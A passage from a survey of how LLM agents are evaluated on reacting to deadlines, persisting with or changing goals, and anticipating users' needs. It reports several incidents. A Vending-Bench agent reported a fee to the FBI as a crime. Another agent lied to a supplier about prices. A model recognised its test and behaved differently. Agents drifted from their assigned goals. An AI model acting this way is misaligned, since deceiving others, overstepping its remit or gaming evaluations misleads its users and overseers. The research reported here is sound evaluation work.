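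At a conference in April 2026, Froger and colleagues presented the benchmark and concluded that models can reason well enough for tasks with deadlines but fail because they generate text too slowly. Slow generation explains why GPT-5 (high) passed an additional third of the scenarios in instant mode, where time spent thinking doesn't count, but not why it still failed the other two-thirds.

### The model, the servers or the harness

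An agent can be late because the model writes a lot of text, the servers generate it slowly, a request fails, or the harness makes the agent do things one at a time. *ARE* acknowledges that the Time scenarios show how hard it is to evaluate a model separately from the system around it.

Gaia2 removes some of these causes. Its clock stops while the harness waits for the model's response, then jumps forward by the time the response took to generate. Slow generation therefore uses up the agent's time, but failed requests don't. Meta's researchers also ran the test in real time, and scores fell, largely because providers limited how often the researchers could send requests. They left those scores out because nobody could reproduce them.

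Generation speed depends on both the model and its provider, which can run the same model faster on better hardware or with fewer customers sharing it, but the same paper treats speed as a property of the model. A Time score from September 2025 describes a model as its provider served it that month. This is useful to someone choosing an assistant, who will experience the delays, but instant mode is a better test of whether the model understands deadlines.

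The harness is harder to rule out as a cause of the low Time scores. *ARE* says that some Time scenarios are "challenging or even impossible" with one tool call per step because they require several actions at almost the same moment. For the later paper, Froger and colleagues tested a harness that lets the model make several calls at once. Claude 4 Sonnet's Time score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%, and GPT-5 (minimal) rose from 5.2% to 6.7%. GPT-5 (low) fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, although it was 207 seconds faster on average. They concluded that the models, not the harness, were limiting the scores.

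The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that making calls in parallel was not enough. An agent that sends three messages at once still can't read a reply while it is thinking. The experiment also left out GPT-5 (high), the model with the most to gain. Gaia2's standard set-up discards a model's private reasoning after every step, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness once did, so the model may spend time repeating earlier reasoning. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up may not suit GPT-5 or Claude.

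Other researchers have changed the harness more radically. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, an agent plays scenes based on the video game Doom. One part of the agent thinks in the background while another picks an action on every frame. This agent reacted much faster than one that used the same model but had to finish thinking before acting, and it kept the benefits of reasoning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) likewise combined a quick, reactive process with a slower, planning one. In three games that continued while the agent thought, the combination consistently outperformed either process alone when the games were demanding and time was short. A harness that lets the model watch and think at the same time can therefore greatly improve reactivity.

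Delegating work can cause another kind of delay. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses harnesses in which a lead agent hands tasks to sub-agents and can revise their instructions only after they finish. Suppose a sub-agent works for *H* steps, and a change at a random point makes its instructions out of date. If a correction is useful only within δ steps of the change, the chance that the lead agent intervenes in time is at most δ/*H*. For a 20-step task and a four-step window, the chance is at most one in five.

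Feng and colleagues let the sub-agent pause at any point and ask for new instructions or tools. This raised success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest alternative across three benchmarks, including Gaia2. The method works only if the sub-agent detects that something is wrong.

### Gaia2 since 2025

Gaia2's public scores are out of date. A June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists 16 entries, all submitted by Meta in September 2025, with GPT-5 (high) still ranked first. These scores are poor evidence about newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

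By autumn 2026, researchers were using Gaia2 with newer software and often under different conditions. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, connected Gaia2 to an Apple system that runs ready-made harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex unmodified. To check that this didn't change the test, they ran the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 1,050 times across 25 Time and 25 Adaptability scenarios. A run on Apple's system and a run on the original disagreed about as often as two runs on the same system.

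Apple's system also makes a harness's own timers follow the simulated clock, so an agent can set an alarm and have the harness wake it days later. For example, it can set a reminder to check for a reply on Thursday instead of waiting all week.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Gaia2 to train models as well as test them. It divides the 800 public scenarios into 458 for training, 153 for validation and 189 for testing, with separate phone data for each group. It also changes the harness, shortens what the agent sees and uses a different model as judge, so its scores would not be comparable with Meta's even for the same model. Because developers can now train on the public scenarios, a high score on the full set may partly reflect that training.

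### Deadlines measured in seconds

Several newer tests use games and websites that change every second or faster. *ROAR* (2026) puts several agents in a shooting game that advances at fixed intervals, whether or not they have finished thinking. Each agent runs separately and stores its latest action for the game to read, so a slow agent can't delay the game or the other players, as it would if they took turns.

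*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 30 web tasks and 20 games in October 2026. In one web task the agent must win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game it steers a moving snake towards apples. The agent receives a new screenshot every second, but misses those taken while it is generating text.

Six of the models also played under three different clocks. The wall clock runs for as long as the model takes to respond. The paused clock stops while the model thinks, like the clock in a synchronous test. The token clock advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so a model that writes 640 tokens before acting is ten seconds late, no matter how fast its servers are. This clock separates a model's own choices from its provider's hardware better than Gaia2's two modes do, because it still penalises a model for thinking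 too long.

With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, 30% on the token clock and 14% on the wall clock. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 70% on the paused clock, but 34% on the token clock and 24% on the wall clock. Server speed does not affect the token clock, yet both models completed less than half as many tasks on it as on the paused clock.

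More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused, but not always when it was running. On the token clock, Claude Opus 5 did better with low reasoning effort (44%) than with high effort (30%), while Moonshot's Kimi K3 improved from 24% to 36% with high effort. GPT-5's results on Gaia2 a year earlier showed a similar but more uniform pattern.

Fast models did not solve the problem either. Jev 1.13, which returns a decision without writing any text, responded in under a second but succeeded on all three attempts for only 8% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra with high effort did best on this measure, at 36%. The highest single-attempt success rate on the wall clock was 44%.

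Tang and colleagues had an AI judge assign a main cause to each of 2,326 failed attempts. It attributed 41% of them to three problems with timing, which roughly match the three parts of reactivity:

- Thinking for too long (19%). In Gomoku, a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the deadline in its reasoning, then rechecked coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed.
- Misjudging whether to act or wait (13%). In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra with low effort saw a gap in the road coming and clear pavement to its right, but waited a second and crashed.
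- Losing track of a change (9%). GPT-5.6 Sol had to close the bookings for two cancelled cruises and did so, but an update then reopened one of them. The new status was on its screen, and it moved on without closing the booking again.

In many of the other failures, the agent never finished the attempt or made mistakes in operating the screen. These problems can also prevent a timely response, but they are not failures to react.

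People and models did well on different tasks. Five people from a group of 27 attempted each task. They succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks they succeeded in only 7.3%, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra, probably because they needed longer to read unfamiliar rules. Success on the web tasks therefore probably depends partly on reading speed. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. A ten-second delay causes failure in a driving game but makes no practical difference to an assistant with an hour to warn someone about a meeting.

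## Persisting with a goal and knowing when to change plan

Reacting to every change can stop an agent from finishing its work. An assistant that dropped a half-written report each time an email arrived would catch every rescheduled meeting but never deliver the report. An agent also has to judge which changes call for a new plan and which to ignore.

### The balance problem

According to Wooldridge, it is easy to build a program that only pursues goals or one that only reacts. Any ordinary procedure in a language such as Pascal pursues a goal. The programmer assumes certain starting conditions and writes steps that lead from them to a specified result. The procedure works as long as nothing else disturbs those conditions and the result stays worth having. A purely reactive program keeps responding to whatever happens. It is hard to build a program that follows a plan systematically, drops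 it when it can't work or no longer serves a purpose, and still doesn't spend all its time reacting. In 1999 Wooldridge called this problem "essentially still open".

He illustrates it with two kinds of manager. One keeps working on a project long after it has stopped mattering or the plan is clearly going to fail. The other switches projects too often to achieve anything. At the end of the year, both may have nothing to show for their work.

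Wooldridge returns to the problem when he describes belief-desire-intention architectures, which are agent designs based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do. Such an agent stores beliefs about the world, desires (the options open to it) and intentions (the options it has committed to). An intention should survive a setback, so a graduate who intends to become an academic should apply elsewhere if their first PhD application fails. But the graduate should give up the intention if it clearly can't succeed or if the reason for it disappears. For example, someone who chose academia expecting an easy life might give up the plan on learning that academics have to teach.

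The agent has to stop and reconsider an intention to find out whether it still makes sense, and this takes time and computation. If it seldom reconsiders, it risks behaving like the first manager, and if it does so constantly, it risks behaving like the second.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers tested this trade-off long before language models could act as agents. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a grid world that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks. The grid contains obstacles, tiles and holes, and the robot earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world to find out which way of thinking suits which conditions.

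Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before making another, with cautious agents, which stop to reconsider at every opportunity. The experiment relied on two quantities:

- Effectiveness is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. If holes worth 200 points appear and the agent collects 120, its effectiveness is 0.6.
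- The rate of world change, written γ, is the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's. When γ is high, holes come and go quickly in the time the agent needs for one step.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. But when the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a plan could no longer succeed or a better opportunity had appeared.

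The cause is the time that deliberation takes. Suppose making a plan and moving one square each take one unit of time, and a hole is ten squares away. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 11 units, while a cautious agent, which plans before every move, arrives after 20. If the hole lasts for 15 units, only the bold agent reaches it. But if the hole vanishes after four, the bold agent wastes seven more units walking to an empty square, while the cautious agent notices the next time it plans. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by checking. Ideally an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know that in advance.

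Kinny and Georgeff could set how bold their agents were, but LLM agents have no such setting. The harness calls the model after each tool result, so the model can reconsider at every step, but it may just continue with what it was doing. Time spent thinking can hurt an agent's performance more in Gaia2, where the clock runs while the model thinks, than in a test that waits for the agent's next action.

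### Running a vending machine

Vending-Bench, which belongs to the second kind, tests whether an agent can keep running a simple business over a long period. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced it in *Vending-Bench* on behalf of Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines sales from the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. Each action moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the money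 still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours. The table shows some of their results from February 2025.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
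| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The best run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was impressive. It tracked the remaining stock and average sales of each product and discovered that it sold more at weekends. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually after the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. When it told its helper to stock the machine, the helper reported an error. The agent only had to wait for the delivery notice or check again later, but several runs went badly off course instead:

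- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that "the business is dead".
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent a demand every day, and its deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.
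- o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and it started selling again.

These agents don't fit neatly into Wooldridge's two types. Haiku was stubborn about its refund while being distracted from selling drinks. Sonnet gave up its goal because of a false belief about a delivery. In another short run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began researching permits for a new site, although the cause was that it had not worked out how to stock it.

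A simple lack of memory space does not explain the failures. The harness gave each model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. But across nine models, the correlation between the day this memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Nine models are still too few to rule out some effect of memory.

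Financial pressure also seemed to matter. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It tended to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day instead of trying to make sales.

### The second version and the 2026 scores

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' current version of the test, the agent runs the vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money in its bank account at the end. The starting money and daily fee are unchanged. The agent's instructions are to maximise profit, and they state that its score depends "solely" on the final balance, but it has to work out the steps itself. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

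The new version gives an agent many more reasons to change its plan. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after luring the agent in. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. An agent can earn more by bargaining patiently, but it usually does better to leave a dishonest supplier.

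In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones:

| Model | New or earlier | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | New | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Earlier | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | New | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | $9,235 |
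| Claude Fable 5.1 | Earlier | $5,422 |

These balances can't be compared with the net worth figures from 2025, because the rules and the length of the runs differ. But the strongest models no longer lose track of the task as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy stock at good prices. That suggests the differences in their results now depend less on staying on task and more on buying well. When Andon Labs released the benchmark, it estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

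The score also leaves out the cost of the agent's thinking. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees would shrink Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. In the Tileworld, by contrast, an agent that thought too much lost points directly.

In November, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, ranked a surprisingly low 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible traps, which was partly justified, since the designers did plan for suppliers to cheat and fail. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The low rank may therefore reflect how the model behaves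 when it thinks it is being tested more than how it would run a real shop.

### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs has also moved its tests into the real world. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had by then installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with LLM agents deciding what to stock and how much to charge.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, the agents also have to come up with the business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting for each one. They could not contact potential customers uninvited or get help from people, and they had to deliver every product within 24 hours.

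All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left all its money in the bank would have ranked first. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while Gemini 4 Neon's made one sale and lost an average of $256.

Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of whether the agents would have persisted with a good idea or dropped a bad one. The original Vending-Bench deals with idleness better, because an agent that does nothing loses $2 a day, so $500 lasts 250 days.

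### Goal drift in a simulated fund

A business test mixes many skills, so a low score could have many causes. Experiments on goal drift isolate one such cause, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The firm's stocks fell into two groups, one good for profits and the other for low carbon emissions, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

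The experiment tested for both faults in Wooldridge's managers. To test for distraction, the researchers gave the agent one goal and then sent it news and emails that favoured the other. An agent told to cut emissions, for example, might hear from stakeholders that the fund should focus more on profits. None of these messages told it to change its goal. To test for stubbornness, they told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell the old ones.

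They measured drift through action by comparing each test run with an undisturbed run:

*drift through action* = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available money the agent put into the right stocks in the undisturbed run, and φ_e is the same share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio still in stocks the agent should have sold. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and negative results count as 0.

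The four models from 2024 were easy to distract when the prompt simply stated the goal. Agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called the goal the agent's "one and only goal". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit under the weaker prompt. They may have taken the emails as legitimate guidance from people whose views a fund manager should consider. If so, part of the measured drift came from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, and the test provides no way to separate this from distraction.

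Switching goals was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs and fell only slightly short in selling old stocks, even after 64 steps. An agent may change its plan only partly, buying the right new stocks but keeping the wrong old ones. Across the models, drift through this kind of inaction was consistently higher than drift through action.

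Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. A long stretch of meaningless text caused much less drift than a long period of trading, so the agents were probably not just losing track of a distant instruction. But when the researchers filled the history with examples of the agent replying in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

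*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, mostly from 2025. Its drift score depends on the agent's current investments, so an agent that strays and then corrects itself can return to zero. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon profit, GPT-4o mini drifted but the newer models hardly did.

That resilience often failed when a newer model took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had spent 30 steps drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version of the goal-switching test, where the newer models took over after a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the old ones.

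In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. So a model can resist distracting emails very well and still fail to follow a real change of goal.

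The wording of the instructions also mattered. GPT-5-mini struggled until it was told explicitly in the prompt that its budget included the stocks it already held, after which it followed the goal consistently. At least for this model, the apparent stubbornness came partly from uncertainty about the instruction. The models tested were already about a year old by late 2026, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would inherit drift in the same way is an open question.

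### Why profit alone can't identify the fault

A profit figure alone doesn't show whether an agent stuck to a failing plan or lost track of its goal. In the original Vending-Bench, the worst runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both ended with $476 and no sales. An agent could reach that figure by emailing one unresponsive supplier every day, researching new locations, or doing nothing. *AutoVend* (2026) points out in a review of such benchmarks that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Some newer benchmarks therefore trace gains and losses to individual actions.

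A high bank balance also doesn't show whether the agent earned its profit honestly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs found the lie by reading the model's messages and reasoning.

To identify the fault, a tester needs a log of what happened in the simulation, what the agent saw, and what it did before and after each event. The tester could plant two kinds of event in the year. Some, such as the closure of the main supplier, should change the agent's plan. Others, such as an advertisement for a different business, should not. Suppose two agents both finish with $4,000, with these records:

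| | Changed plan after an event that mattered | Changed plan after an event that didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Agent A and agent B make the same profit, but agent A is stubborn and agent B is easily distracted. Some agents in the AI Village, a shared workspace for open-ended goals, showed a fault like agent B's when they left their assigned goals to work on spreadsheets.

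Even these counts need checking against the rest of the log. If agent A never opened the email about its supplier, it failed to notice the change, so it wasn't being stubborn. If it opened the email but wrote in its notes that the supplier was still trading, it had a false belief. It persisted for no good reason only if it understood the news and kept ordering from the closed supplier. A tester can check an agent's notes against the true state of the simulation. That check would have exposed the mistake about deliveries on the first morning.

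What an agent buys, sells or stops doing is better evidence of its goal than what it says its goal is. Arike and colleagues found that agents' stated goals largely matched their behaviour, but Menon and colleagues found newer models that identified the right goal and didn't act on it.

The tester also must judge each decision by what the agent could have known at the time. Waiting another day for a late delivery may be sensible even if the goods never come, and an agent that abandons a good supplier for no good reason may happen to find a cheaper one. In a simulation, the tester can reduce the effect of luck by saving the state just before an event and running the agent from there many times, with and without the event. If the agent changes its plan equally often in both cases, the event did not cause the change.

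## Pro-activeness: finding work nobody asked for

An agent that runs a vending machine plans its own steps toward a goal that somebody else chose. People would also like an assistant to notice needs they never mentioned, such as a visa they still have to apply for. To test this, researchers have to create a need without telling the agent about it.

### Two senses of pro-activeness

The word covers two abilities:

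- Initiative in pursuing an assigned goal. The agent knows what outcome its user wants and takes steps towards it that nobody specified.
- Anticipation of a latent need. The agent notices something its user would want done but has not asked for.

Suppose an office manager named Priya asks each of two assistants to organise her team's move to another floor. Her inbox also contains an email showing that she needs a visa for a conference next month. Assistant A shows initiative on the move. It finds out that the movers need the goods lift, reserves it and gets the desks labelled, all without further instructions. But it shows no anticipation, because it reads the conference email and does nothing about the visa, which is unrelated to the move. Assistant B shows anticipation by drafting the visa application before Priya has thought of it, but it lacks initiative and stops after every step of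 the move to ask her what to do next.

The 1995 definition mainly describes initiative in pursuing goals. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) combine this initiative with anticipation, which they take from research on personal assistants. They define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request.

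The two abilities merge when the assigned goal is broad. If Priya's standing instruction is "make my working life easier", dealing with the visa is part of that goal. But a tester still learns more by scoring the two separately, because assistant A needs to get better at noticing and assistant B at getting on with the job.

Neither ability is the same as working unsupervised. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, point out that an agent can work alone for hours on a task somebody gave it. They also consider a scheduled run less than fully proactive. If Priya sets her assistant to check everyone's visas on the first of each month, she is the one who saw the need for the check. Based on public documentation, they placed four of five widely used coding agents at this scheduled level and the fifth at a lower level, where the agent runs only on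 request.

### Predicting a task from recent events

An early formulation for language models comes from Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*. At each moment *t* the agent makes a prediction:

*P*ₜ = *f*(*E*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *S*ₜ)

Here *E*ₜ stands for events such as a new email, *A*ₜ for what the user is doing and *S*ₜ for the state of the computer, including open web pages. The prediction *P*ₜ is either a task the user might want done or no task. It counts as correct if the user accepts the proposed task, or if it proposes no task and the user needs no help.

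The test set has 233 events from coding, writing and daily life, modelled on recordings of real computer use. The main measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the agent offers most of the help people want and makes few offers they don't want. The best result, 66.47%, came from a small open model that Lu and colleagues trained on thousands of similar events.

They also had to train a judge on human decisions, because GPT-4o approved every unneeded offer of help in their sample and nearly every failure to offer help that people wanted. The trained judge reached an F1 score of 91.8% against the majority view of three annotators.

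### One problem among eighty documents

The need may emerge only from several documents written over weeks, not from the latest event. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides pro-activeness into searching for signs of trouble, identifying the problem and resolving it. Its benchmark, PROBE, has 1,000 cases. In each, the agent receives a profile of an imaginary office worker, about 79 documents, such as emails and calendar entries, and a list of about 25 possible actions. The documents contain evidence of one serious problem, called a bottleneck, and exactly one of the actions resolves it.

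In one case, a finance manager needs data for a report due at Monday's review. The file arrived in the wrong format, and the IT department hasn't responded in three days to a request to convert it. The list of actions includes escalating an unresolved support ticket. It also includes sensible actions that wouldn't help, such as updating the project tracker or arranging a training session.

For the search, the agent lists the documents that reveal the problem. GPT-5, for instance, found 59% of the relevant documents, and 73% of those it listed were relevant, which gives an F1 score of 0.65. For identification, an LLM judge gives one point if every detail is right and half a point if only the essential ones are. For resolution, the agent gets one point if it picks the right action and fills in all the critical details, such as the recipient and the deadline, half a point if it picks the right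 action and fills in most of them, and otherwise nothing.

| Model | Search (F1) | Identification | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the top result as 40% success from start to finish. The figure is an average that gives half a point for partly resolved cases, so an agent could reach it by resolving 40% of cases perfectly, or 20% perfectly and another 40% partly.

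The three steps also depend on each other less than their order suggests. Kimi K2 identified problems almost as well as GPT-5, though it listed few of the right documents. DeepSeek-R1 described the problems too vaguely to score on identification, yet sometimes chose the right action.

When a model misidentified a problem, it usually got the cause wrong (65% to 85% of these errors, depending on the model), and it often blamed the wrong person. When a model identified the problem correctly but still failed, it had picked the wrong action only about 10% of the time. Most of these failures happened because it left out a critical detail or filled one in wrongly.

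Searching was much harder when the agent couldn't see all the documents at once. With every document in its input, GPT-5-mini did about as well as GPT-5. It scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on resolution in three common agent harnesses that gave it search tools instead. Search tools are useful when the agent knows what to look for, but here it didn't know whether the problem was a late file or a missed training course.

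Three people also tried 25 cases each, with the irrelevant documents removed and the relevant ones summarised. They averaged 0.71 on identification and 0.67 on resolution. Since they fell well short of full marks even with only the relevant evidence, some cases probably have debatable answers, and a perfect score may not be a realistic target.

### Offering help to someone who is busy

PROBE does not test whether an agent knows when to speak up, because the imaginary worker never does anything and every case calls for action. Finding useful work and scheduling it well seem to be largely separate skills. Oh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between the two across 23 combinations of model and harness in Proactivity-Gym, a test that simulates a user over several days.

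Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, argue that a fair test needs a user who acts and responds. They point out that events in the test by Lu and colleagues were only text, and that neither the simulated user nor the agent operated any apps. Their framework, PARE, builds on the simulated phone behind Gaia2 and adds a user, played by GPT-5-mini, who taps through the phone's apps.

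The user and the assistant have different access to this phone. The user sees one screen at a time and can do only what that screen allows. To send a message, for example, the user has to open the app, find and open the conversation, and then write. A notification shows the user only the beginning of an email, while the assistant receives the whole email. The assistant can also look up data in any app directly and sees every action the user takes, but the user can't see what the assistant is doing.

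Suppose the user has left a shopping list half finished, and a flatmate writes that they have run out of soap. A good assistant connects the two and offers to add soap to the list. In PARE, the assistant can only read, wait or suggest until the user accepts a proposal. It can then make changes in all the apps and carries out the plan. The user and the assistant take turns for up to ten rounds.

The benchmark has 143 such scenarios, and Nathani and colleagues ran each model on them four times. In the table, the proposal rate is the share of the assistant's turns in which it suggested something.

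| Model | Success | Success in all four runs | Proposal rate | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

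Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded equally often, but Claude made fewer proposals and the user accepted more of them. GPT-5 made the most proposals and succeeded less often than either. Acceptance is a poor substitute for success. The user accepted nearly two-thirds of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, but it often failed to carry them out.

The most revealing error was making a proposal too early. For example, when an email arrives, the assistant reads it in full and offers to schedule a meeting, but the user has seen only the first line, so they ignore the offer and open the email. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals, 18% were premature, compared with 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's.

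Some of these proposals may have been good. About two-thirds of the proposals that led the user to investigate were still unanswered when the test ended after ten rounds, so a longer test might have produced higher scores. The reaction also depends on the simulated user's character. Nathani and colleagues told the model playing the user to be strict, and they acknowledge that some real people would accept a proposal without checking it. The ranking of the assistants stayed the same when a different model played the user.

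The best models also looked up more information before addressing the user, making about 20 look-ups per scenario compared with 9 for Gemma. Nathani and colleagues conclude that a model must gather enough information before it can guess a user's goal. The figures fit that conclusion, but stronger models may simply take more actions of every kind.

### Picking up hints in a conversation

An assistant can also take the initiative inside an ordinary conversation, by adding something useful to an answer. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, test this with 198 dialogues that contain 624 trigger points, which are turns where they score the assistant's reply. The triggers fall at three moments:

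| Moment | Usual turns | Triggers | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 1–3 | 201 | Infers an unstated need from one detail |
| Critical | 4–7 | 232 | Combines two or more details into a new conclusion |
| Recovery | 8–10 | 191 | Adds something specific and useful after the user says the job is done |

In one Emergent trigger, a user asks what belongs in the review package for a street design that is 60% complete, and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. One model warned that the missing coordination could delay the schedule, explained how to protect it, and passed. GPT-5.5 mostly returned the checklist the user had requested and received partial credit.

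At a Recovery trigger, a user preparing an event says the paperwork is finished and the car needs loading tomorrow. A reply that wishes the user a safe drive fails. A better reply suggests loading the equipment in reverse order of setup, so that the items needed first come out first.

Each dialogue involves three models. A planner decides which details the user will reveal, and writes the scoring rule for a trigger before the assistant replies. A second model turns the plan into the user's messages, in one of 24 styles ranging from terse to chatty and from friendly to hostile. The assistant sees only the conversation. The user reveals at most one important new detail per message, because an assistant given them all at once would only have to summarise them.

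Harfi and colleagues recorded the dialogues once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. They then had 16 models answer the trigger turns, so that every model faced the same conversation and the same rules. These are the pass rates for six of them:

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
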